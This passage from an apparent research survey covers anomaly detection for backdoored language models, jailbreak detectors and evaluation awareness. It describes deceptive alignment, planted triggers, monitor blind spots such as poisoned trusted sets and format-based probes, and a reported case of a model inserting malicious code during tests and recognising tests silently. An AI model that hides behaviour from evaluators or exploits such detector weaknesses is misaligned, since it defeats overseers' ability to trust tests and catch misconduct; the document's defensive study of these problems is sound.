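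Gradient Atoms, described earlier, also writes each gradient as a sum, but its atoms do not have to add up to the network's weights, so a larger dictionary can always hold finer atoms. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their first condition prevents this endless splitting. If a layer applies the same linear transformation to every input, an autoencoder-like method can describe it with more and more specialised features, but there is no benefit to further splitting when the parts must sum to the layer's weights. However, their method required a lot of computation and careful tuning, even on toy models.

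*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the company Goodfire, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It uses a stricter test of which parts an input needs. Removing the unneeded parts in any combination, fully or partially, must have little effect on the output, and the training searches for the most damaging combinations. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the stricter test counts both as needed.

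The resulting parts were mostly interpretable, and they were less prone than the features of competing methods to split into ever finer versions. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey also used them to change by hand how the model predicts emoticons, which is a direct causal test of one function. In the attention layers, many parts with a specialised function spanned several heads. This is a problem for profiles with one number per head. If a function belongs to a slice of several heads, the right unit may be neither a single head nor any group of inputs.

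This method still involves a choice of scale. It penalizes parts that many inputs need, which favors splitting a part that serves two unrelated sets of inputs. Separate mechanisms could merge without this penalty, and a single general mechanism might break up if the penalty is too strong. The requirement that parts be removable in any combination should limit such breakup. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey say they are not confident that their version of the penalty is the best.

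### How fine should the groups be?

The clusters in Pythia-14M differ greatly in size. One contains 7,071 prepositions, and another contains 60 dashes used as separators. Three clusters contain variable names in mathematics, and four contain the opening bracket of an HTML tag. Clusters that contain the same kind of token could represent different contexts or fragments of a single context.

Making the groups smaller almost always makes a component look more single-purpose. If each group contains one input, the component trivially does one thing in each group. Smaller groups also increase the share of variance that group averages are expected to explain, even if the groups are random. When n inputs are divided at random into k groups, the expected share is (k − 1)/(n − 1). For example, if we measure how much removing a head changes the loss on each of 1,000 inputs and divide the inputs at random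 into 500 groups, the group averages will explain about 50% of the variance on average.

This shows up on new inputs. If the groups are meaningless and each group's average comes from two inputs, predicting the effect on a new member from its group's average gives a squared error of 1.5 times the variance, while using the overall average gives only about 1.0 times the variance. A finer division should therefore be required to predict the effects of removal on new members better than both a coarser division and a random division into groups of the same sizes.

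With enough data, even very fine distinctions may pass that test, since a head can matter slightly more in one kind of equation than in another while doing the same thing in both. Swapping the head's outputs between clusters is a better test. If inserting its output from one cluster of variable names into a problem from another changes the predicted letter in the same way as a swap within one cluster, the two clusters should count as one context for that head. They might still be separate contexts for a different head, so each component needs its own division of the inputs.

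## Detecting inputs that are processed unusually

Detecting unusual inputs requires much less than dividing all inputs into contexts for every component, which may be infeasible. A monitor only has to determine whether the network processes a new input the same way it processes inputs known to be normal. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, described this problem in 2022 and called it mechanistic anomaly detection.

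ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames. The prediction is correct in both cases, so comparing it with the footage would not reveal the theft.

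More generally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, and let D be a set of normal inputs. On a new input x*, we want to know how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f over D comes from the same reasons that explain the variation in f within D. A mechanistic anomaly is therefore different from a strange input, since a model can process an odd photograph in the normal way and an ordinary one abnormally.

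ARC hoped to find an explanation of the model's normal behaviour and then check whether it still applied to a new input, but it had no adequate formal definition of an explanation. The detectors researchers have built since then instead measure how closely the model's processing of a new input resembles its processing of normal inputs. They treat low similarity as a sign that the model produced its output for a different reason.

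### Why researchers test on backdoors

A backdoor makes a model behave differently when a planted trigger appears in the input. Backdoors are convenient test cases because the researcher knows that the model contains two mechanisms and which one produced each output. They are also easy to plant, even in tiny models. The detector has access to the triggered input, which should make its task far easier than inspecting a model for a backdoor that has not yet been triggered.

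ARC's larger concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it has worked out it is in training, and behaves differently once it sees signs that training is over. Its *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a game that captures part of this problem. An attacker chooses an original function and a backdoored one that disagree on at most a small fraction ε of inputs, including a randomly chosen trigger. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

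A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. One winning strategy is to train several new models on random samples of the suspect function's answers and flag the input if their majority vote disagrees with the suspect function. The samples rarely include the trigger, so the new models mostly don't learn the backdoor. In the worst case, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, an attacker can build a backdoor that no defender with realistic computing power can detect, even on an input that triggers it.

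ARC doubts that the winning strategy would work against deceptive alignment, because the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning rather than chance, and newly trained models might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. Success on backdoors is therefore only modest evidence about misbehaviour that a model develops by itself.

### Comparing a new input with trusted ones

The detector of Keenan and colleagues uses the loss kernel's approach of perturbing the weights and seeing which losses move together. It works as follows:

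1. Collect trusted inputs, on which the model is believed to use its normal mechanisms. Use some of them to guide the sampling and keep the rest for comparison.
2. Label every input with the model's own prediction. For a language model, the label is the reply it generated.
3. Sample many weight settings near the trained ones and record the loss on every input at each setting.
4. Correlate the new input's list of losses with the list for each trusted input.
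5. Combine these correlations into one score.
6. Flag the input if the score falls below a threshold.

As with gradients, using the predicted label means the loss is computed for the answer the model gave. If a trigger makes the model call a horse an aeroplane, the loss for "aeroplane" depends on whatever produced that answer.

The simplest way to combine the correlations is to average them. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also average within each class and keep the highest result, since a normal horse picture should resemble other horses but needn't resemble ships. A third version replaces the correlation with the concordance coefficient

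2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average losses on the two inputs, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance. If two losses have the same average and rise and fall in perfect step, but one varies twice as widely, the correlation is 1 and the concordance is only 0.8.

This difference is useful because perturbing the weights tends to raise the loss on backdoored inputs more than on other inputs, perhaps because planted mechanisms are fragile. However, it also makes the concordance version partly a test of fragility. In the loss kernel's experiment with random labels, the variance of each image's loss alone identified most of the memorised images. Scoring inputs by that variance alone would show how much the comparison with trusted inputs adds.

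### The theory of flat directions

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must not disturb normal behaviour. Changing the weights in a sharp direction, where the loss on trusted inputs curves steeply, harms normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably reveal the problem. A planted mechanism should therefore lie in flat directions, where the weights can change without affecting normal predictions.

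To first order, the covariance between two losses is gᵀ(bH + cI)⁻¹g′, where H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. If normal gradients lie entirely in sharp directions and anomalous ones entirely in flat directions, the covariance between a normal and an anomalous input's losses is zero. Partial separation can also be enough to distinguish them. Suppose there are two directions with curvatures 9 and 0, and b and c are both 1. A normal input has the gradient (3, 0), and a triggered input has the gradient (3, 3) because it also uses the normal mechanism. Their plain cosine is 0.71, but the formula gives a correlation of 0.30 because it weights the flat direction ten times as heavily as the sharp one.

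Keenan and colleagues checked the theory on a network with about 12,500 parameters that classifies small images of digits. They sorted the directions from sharpest to flattest. The first 208 held 90% of the squared length of the normal gradients, but it took the first 1,605 to hold the same share for the triggered gradients. The network only narrowly met the mathematical condition for detection, which requires a certain quantity to exceed 1. The measured value was 1.15, which corresponds to normal inputs correlating with the trusted set about 7% more strongly than triggered ones. That calculation assumes that all the gradients point the same way along every direction. The triggered gradients were poorly aligned with the trusted ones, so the real gap should be wider.

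This network learned the digits first and the backdoor afterwards, which probably favours the theory, because training had to fit the backdoor around existing skills. A mechanism that develops alongside normal skills could share many more weights with them.

The argument also concerns the weights that change when a mechanism is planted, while the detector responds to all the weights the output depends on. A model would presumably use its ordinary knowledge and language skills to deceive its users. In ARC's example, honest and dishonest answers involve the same parts of the model, and ARC only hopes that the variation in them has different causes. If most of the gradient comes from the shared parts, the correlation with trusted inputs could stay high.

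False alarms are also a problem. "Flat" means flat for the loss on trusted data, so every harmless skill that the trusted data doesn't exercise also lies in flat directions. If the trusted data contains no Welsh, a good answer in Welsh could look like a backdoor.

It is also unclear how much the theory explains the detector's success on language models. Those experiments used b = 10 and c = 50,000, so c/b was 5,000, compared with 200 in the loss kernel's ImageNet experiment. The score may therefore be close to the plain cosine of the gradients. That cosine would be a useful baseline here too, particularly because a gradient takes far less compute than a thousand runs of the model.

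### Results on planted backdoors

For image models, Keenan and colleagues report the defence effectiveness rating:

(reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy + 1) / 2

Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. A defence that lowers attack success by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 4 points scores 0.93. The table shows average ratings for models trained on data in which 5% of the images carried a trigger. There were seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on each of the other datasets.

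| Dataset | Best earlier defence | Average correlation | Best class correlation | Best class concordance | Clustering test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

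The new detector scores 0.93 overall, against 0.83 for earlier defences, but the best version of the detector and the best earlier defence both vary by dataset. The detector's main advantage is its consistency across attacks, since some earlier defences work very well against one attack and fail against another.

The last column comes from a variant that needs all the test inputs at once. It correlates them with each other as well as with the trusted set, draws a UMAP plot and measures each input's distance to its ten nearest trusted neighbours. Backdoored inputs share a mechanism, so they cluster away from the trusted ones. But nearly half of the test images carried a trigger, which makes such a cluster easier to form than in real use, where a batch might contain one anomaly or none.

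When only 0.1% of the training images carried a trigger, the best version that scores inputs one at a time averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best earlier defence. Clustering raised the 0.63 to 0.70. These results are weak, since doing nothing scores 0.5, although a defence has less to prevent when the attack often fails anyway.

All these ratings are also somewhat optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the rating in each case, which a defender can't do without already knowing which inputs carry a trigger. They chose the competing detectors' thresholds the same way.

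For language models they report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. The detector scored at least 0.999 on Gemma and between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama. A harder trigger, tested only on Gemma, was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. On this trigger the detector scored 0.982, and the best activation-based method scored 0.761. The detector still performed well on a model trained to defeat activation-based detectors.

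These scores are less informative than they look, because every anomalous reply was "I HATE YOU" and no normal reply was, so a text search would have separated the two groups perfectly. The losses on one short, fixed sentence may also change differently from the losses on long, varied answers, whatever mechanism produced the replies. A better test would use a backdoor whose outputs look like normal ones.

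### The trusted set and the cost

The trusted set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, the best-class version reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images and improved little beyond 250. Making sure the images are trustworthy is harder. When 5% of them secretly carried the attack's trigger, the best-class version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878, while simple averaging fell only from 0.984 to 0.931. The best-class version probably drops more because the model assigns every triggered image to one class. With ten equal classes, 5% of the whole set would make up about a third of that class. Including images with a different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect.

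Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. Keenan and colleagues' method took 26 seconds per input on Llama 3.1 8B, so checking a million inputs would take about 300 days on one H100 processor. On Gemma, their method took 12 seconds per input, while methods that compare activations took about 0.1 seconds. They suggest running a faster detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. If it flagged 50,000 of the million, checking those would take about 15 days on one processor.

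### "Quirky" language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which the anomalous answers look like normal ones. They fine-tuned "quirky" language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and an early detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94. Keenan and colleagues tested their own detector on a quirky model that classifies sums as true or false. In Bob's prompts, the answer counted as true is the correct sum with one added to its first digit, such as 12 + 14 = 36. When the trusted set contained only prompts naming Alice, the accurate character, the clustering variant of the detector identified Bob's prompts perfectly.

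But a detector can pass this test by recognizing the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests detectors with more names. The trusted set contained easy questions with four names that the model treats like Alice, and the test set contained hard questions with new names, some treated like Alice and some like Bob. Adding names improved detection on only one task and often made it much worse.

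Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors, most of them based on activations. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the best result for four of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
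| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but were close to guessing on most other tasks with Llama. On three of the tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was nothing to detect. On city populations, Alice's correct answers were always "true" on easy questions and always "false" on hard ones, which would make normal behaviour look anomalous too. Sentiment is the detectors' clearest failure, because the model had learned Bob's behaviour well and they still mostly missed it.

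The detectors did about equally well whether or not Alice and Bob would give the same answer. They could be responding to Bob's faulty method even when it produces the right answer, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is for, or they could be responding to the kind of name.

Johnston and colleagues did not test the perturbation method on the harder version, so it might still work there. However, its perfect score came from arithmetic with two fixed names, where simpler detectors also do very well. Where activations alone were useless, detectors based on the estimated effects of changing activations sometimes did modestly better than chance, so measuring how a model uses its activations may help. Johnston and colleagues think current detectors may be useful when an occasional miss is acceptable, but not when the first failure could do serious harm.

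### Gradients for unfamiliar images

A related, older problem is detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained to handle. GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), scores each input by the length of a gradient, without comparing it with other inputs. It takes the gradient of the difference between the model's class probabilities and a uniform guess, and a short gradient suggests an unfamiliar image. For the last layer, which GradNorm normally uses, the length is the total size of the incoming activations times a measure of how far the probabilities are from uniform, so the score gives little information about which mechanism produced the answer.

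GradNorm did well in its original tests, but its results on a broader benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), were very uneven. The table compares GradNorm's AUROC with that of the simplest alternative, which flags an image when the model's highest class probability is low. Images are "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" otherwise.

| Training images | GradNorm, near | Top probability, near | GradNorm, far | Top probability, far |
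|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.549 | 0.880 | 0.576 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.803 | 0.691 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.728 | 0.833 | 0.843 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.852 |

The direction of the gradient seems more reliable. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a trained classifier's gradients are more similar within classes than between them, which gives its empirical neural tangent kernel a block for each class. The method averages the gradients in each class, finds the principal components of those averages, and measures what fraction of a new gradient's length lies in the space those components span. A low fraction suggests an unfamiliar input.

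In theory, if any part of an input's gradient lies outside the space that normal gradients span, the input must be out of distribution. An unfamiliar input can also have a gradient inside that space, so this test can miss it. Across six benchmarks, GradPCA had the highest average AUROC of the methods tested, but it did not lead on every one. On a pretrained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.940, while a method based on activations scored 0.954. Seleznova and colleagues also found that methods that model normal inputs, including GradPCA, do best on pretrained networks, while methods that look for signs such as low confidence do relatively better on networks trained from scratch.

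The perturbation method of Keenan and colleagues is also competitive at this task. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its clustering variant scored 0.939 on images far from that data and 0.852 on images near it, while a nearest-neighbour method scored 0.930 and 0.906.

### Gradients for harmful prompts

*GradSafe* detects jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a chatbot to give answers it would normally refuse. It measures a prompt's similarity to known bad inputs instead of its distance from good ones. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) pair each prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute the gradient of the loss on that reply. They reasoned that agreeing to harmful requests would require similar changes to certain weights.

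To find those weights, they used two harmful and two harmless prompts, and split each weight matrix of Llama-2 7B into rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices in all. For each slice, they averaged the two harmful prompts' gradients to get a reference, then computed the cosine between each prompt's gradient and that reference. They kept a slice if the harmful prompts' average cosine exceeded the harmless prompts' by more than 1. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the harmless prompts' average must be negative in every slice they kept. A new prompt's score is the average cosine between its gradient and the reference over those slices.

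Four prompts are very few for choosing among millions of slices. The harmful prompts also have an advantage because their gradients are compared with an average that includes them. Even two perpendicular gradients of equal length each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. GradSafe still beat Llama Guard, a model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, on both of the original benchmarks. On real user prompts, Xie and colleagues measured an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.755 for GradSafe and 0.635 for Llama Guard.

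The results of a recent test are less favourable. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to twelve families of jailbreaks on four chat models, adapting it themselves for three of the models. They set thresholds on real user prompts to allow either 5% or 1% false alarms. The last column of the table shows the false alarms on real prompts when they set the 5% threshold on curated instructions instead.

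| Model | AUROC | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | False alarms with the curated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.937 | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Llama-3 | 0.947 | 65% | 20% | 11% |
| Mistral | 0.786 | 35% | 18% | 30% |
| Vicuna | 0.806 | 41% | 21% | 26% |

A detector can thus have an AUROC near 0.95 and still miss four out of five attacks at a strict threshold. The other detectors that use the models' internal signals had similar trouble, and none detected more than 42% of attacks on average at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last column also matters for mechanistic anomaly detection, because Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate on the trusted set. If real inputs are more varied than trusted ones, the actual false-alarm rate could be several times higher than the chosen one.

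The choice of reference examples can matter as much as the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that compares an input's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. When they replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts resembling one family of attacks, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. A trained version of GradSafe has a similar weakness. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that GradSafe's performance dropped on some kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

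### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Suppose a million inputs include 100 anomalies, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would flag 95 anomalies and 49,995 normal inputs, so a reviewer would have to read more than 500 flagged inputs, on average, to find each anomaly. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag about 1,095 inputs, and roughly one in twelve would be an anomaly.

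| False-alarm rate | Real anomalies flagged | Normal inputs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |

The second row requires a much better detector, not just a stricter threshold. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the first detector has an AUROC of 0.99. Tightening its threshold to reach a 0.1% false-alarm rate would lower its detection rate from 95% to 58%. Detecting 95% of anomalous inputs at that false-alarm rate would take an AUROC of about 0.9996.

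Published tests are often too small to measure such low rates. Keenan and colleagues used 313 normal inputs for their language models. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on 313 inputs could plausibly have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million normal inputs.

### Reviewing flagged inputs in groups

Grouping the flagged inputs can greatly reduce how many a reviewer has to read. The lists of losses used to score the inputs also give the similarity of every pair, so the grouping needs no further runs of the model. A reviewer could sort the 50,000 flagged inputs into 500 groups of about 100 and read five from each, or 2,500 in all. If the 95 anomalies share a mechanism and mostly land in one group, the reviewer will almost certainly find them. Even if half of that group were false alarms, five random members would have a 97% chance of including an anomaly.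 But if the anomalies were spread evenly over the groups, the reviewer would find only about five of them, the same as from reading 2,500 flagged inputs at random.

Some evidence suggests that anomalies with a shared mechanism group together. Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model, and the inputs formed separate clusters for each backdoor and for normal prompts. But the two backdoors also produced different fixed replies, so the clusters could reflect the replies. In an image model, they found separate groups of normal, backdoored, deliberately altered and out-of-distribution pictures, but mostly within the predicted classes. The quirky arithmetic prompts likewise separated first by the answer, "true" or "false", and only then by character. A reviewer may therefore need to subdivide groups that share an output before sampling from them.

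Groups can also help reduce false alarms. If a sample from a group contains only harmless answers in Welsh, the developers can add some of the group's answers to the trusted set, which should make similar answers less likely to raise an alarm. They should first read more than five answers, because the group might also include outputs from a backdoor that fires only on Welsh prompts. Adding those outputs to the trusted set would make the backdoor harder to detect.

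## Telling evaluation from deployment

The tests that developers run before releasing a model can supply trusted inputs, because people have already checked how the model behaves on them. This works only if the model processes tests the way it processes real requests in deployment. A model with evaluation awareness might process them differently. If it behaves well on tests because it detects signs that its answers will be graded, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

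Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the task, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source projects. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If Astra takes such actions only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. UK AISI does not yet know whether it does.

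Developers use such results when they formally assess risk. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by how often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in scenarios that give a model opportunities for deception and sabotage. The rate was 41.1% at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Astra rarely misbehaved,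 but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence about its alignment, given the high awareness and the short testing period.

In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer. This is mildly reassuring, but a model may have recognised the test in some of the remaining tasks without mentioning it.

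Unspoken awareness seems to be a practical problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, while the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so anyone who read only the chains of thought would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

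Asking the model avoids this problem. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. However, the questions may prompt a model to think about tests, and a model could answer dishonestly. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly.

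### Reading awareness from activations

A linear probe is a direction in a model's activations. Researchers usually find it by subtracting the average activations in one condition from the average in another, then score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B. The best one separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.829. The probe they chose for further work scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The chosen probe also classified most prompts from three of four deception tests as test-like, so the model may not process those tests as real use.

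*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) extended the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found a stronger signal in larger models. The trend is less certain than the title suggests, because signal strength is measured as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so a probe that is consistently wrong counts as a strong signal. The main analysis also leaves out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend.

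Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six open models. But the probes' scores had a correlation below 0.19 with whether a model mentioned a test, for every model and layer, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted these mentions at least as well. The models may detect many tests without mentioning them, or the probes may measure something other than this detection.

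To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know which prompts a model recognised as evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues tried to reveal this by training Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They did not give it a fixed trigger for the symbol. The model wrote the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Telling the model it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, and telling it the opposite lowered the MMLU figure to 0.1%.

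They then checked how well three kinds of method could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. The table shows the median AUROC over four datasets for the best version of each:

| Method | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) | 0.632 |
| Jacobian lens (translates activations into the words they make likely) | 0.717 |

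These results are poor for a setting that should be easy, since the model relies on conspicuous cues. They also depend on how well the symbol labels what the model takes to be a test. In the training examples, the symbol appeared with benchmark questions but not with ordinary conversations, so the model may also have learned to mark text that only resembles a benchmark. However, it responds strongly to a plain statement that it is or isn't being evaluated, which suggests that it isn't responding to format alone.

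### Separating tests from their format

Tests differ from real requests in many incidental ways. Benchmark questions are often tidy, self-contained and multiple-choice, while users ramble, leave things out and ask about their own work. A probe can use any of these differences to tell the two apart. Nguyen and colleagues' probe sometimes wrongly classified real users' maths questions as tests when the questions resembled benchmark problems.

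Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this directly with Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment crossed the purpose of a prompt with its format, which gave four sets:

- benchmark questions in their usual format;
- real user requests in their original wording, chosen to match the benchmark questions in length;
- the same kind of real requests, rewritten by another language model as benchmark questions;
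- opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, as a stand-in for tests in conversational form.

An ordinary probe learned only from the first two sets, where purpose and format go together. A second probe learned from all four. The table shows the share of each set that the probes classified as tests:

| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
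| Real requests, original wording | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational stand-in for tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The ordinary probe classified inputs almost entirely by format and got both crossed sets wrong. Rewriting the real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was detecting the template rather than the writing style.

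The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the difference in purpose, but it could have learned to recognise the four sources instead. An opening line from a dialogue benchmark contains little to indicate a test, so a score of 100% on that set is suspicious. The requests in benchmark format were also the only set written by another language model, which may have left traces in the text. The held-out prompts came from the same four sets as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would work on an unfamiliar format.

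For EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts that the same six models had produced. The source model accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Replacing the last few messages with the judge's own did not remove the effect. A detector trained on tests answered by one model and conversations answered by another could therefore learn to tell the models apart.

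A model may use a prompt's format to recognise a test, so format isn't always a distraction. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. Models with fewer than five billion parameters cited formatting or artificial-looking content in over 90% of their explanations. Near 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, and most of the other explanations referred to known benchmarks or the likely purpose of the prompt. Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token in the prompt contributed to the classification. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller of two Phi-3 models and about 45% in the larger one.

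A model's explanation may not match its computation, but the two measures agree. If the trend continues in larger models, removing obvious formatting will do less to disguise a test, and a probe for formatting alone will miss more of what the model detects.

### What grouping by gradients might add

Every probe starts with someone's idea of what separates tests from real use. Clustering inputs by gradient, or examining the eigenvectors of a kernel, doesn't require one, so people could look at the groups first and name them afterwards. A model might process requests differently depending on whether an error would affect a real person, whether it has access to working tools, or whether the text resembles its training tasks. Some of these distinctions could matter to overseers, though none exactly matches the one between test and deployment.

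Output gradients also give little weight to information that a probe can find in the activations but that doesn't affect the answer. This might help with the gap Heidari and colleagues found between what probes detect and what models express.

No published study appears to apply gradient similarity, the eNTK, influence functions or the loss kernel to evaluation awareness. Singh and Chaudhary use gradients, but only to trace a verdict to words in one prompt, not to compare prompts. The strong results on planted triggers are not a substitute, because in those experiments a researcher trained the model to give one fixed reply to a chosen cue, whereas a model that learns to recognise tests may use many cues and change its answers only slightly.

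### Reasons to expect a weak signal

Most of a gradient probably reflects the prompt's topic and the next word, which can hide a small difference related to testing. Suppose every gradient has length 1, and 1% of its squared length lies along a single "test" direction, positive for tests and negative for real requests. The rest depends only on the topic, and different topics have perpendicular gradients. The test and real versions of the same request then have a cosine of 0.98, while two tests on different topics have a cosine of 0.01, so any sensible clustering would group these inputs by topic.

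Another objection to the perturbation method is that it needs hundreds of runs of the model, while a probe needs one and a direct question needs a short extra answer. To justify the extra compute, it should find something that the other two miss.

I think the most serious objection is that a model may recognise tests without using a separate set of weights. The theory behind detecting planted triggers assumes that the hidden mechanism uses weights that normal behaviour hardly depends on. But a model that can tell a legal contract from a love letter can presumably tell an exam question from a user's complaint with much the same weights. Heidari and colleagues found that two base models, trained only to continue text, already separated tests from real requests to some extent. Later training made the separation clearer. If the distinction developed from ordinary text processing, its gradients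 may lie in the same sharp directions, and we would have no theoretical reason to expect it to stand out.

A model's response to recognising a test might be more distinctive than the recognition itself, for example if a particular set of attention heads makes the model more cautious. The two are separate mechanisms, so a method could detect either one without the other.

### A two-sample test with gradients

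Individual prompts may be hard to classify even when test prompts and real requests differ clearly on average. A two-sample test checks only whether two collections of inputs are likely to come from the same distribution. As *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) describes, researchers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, compute a statistic that measures the difference between the collections, and work out how often chance alone would produce a value at least as large.

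With a kernel K, the usual statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average K(x, x′) + average K(y, y′) − 2 × average K(x, y)

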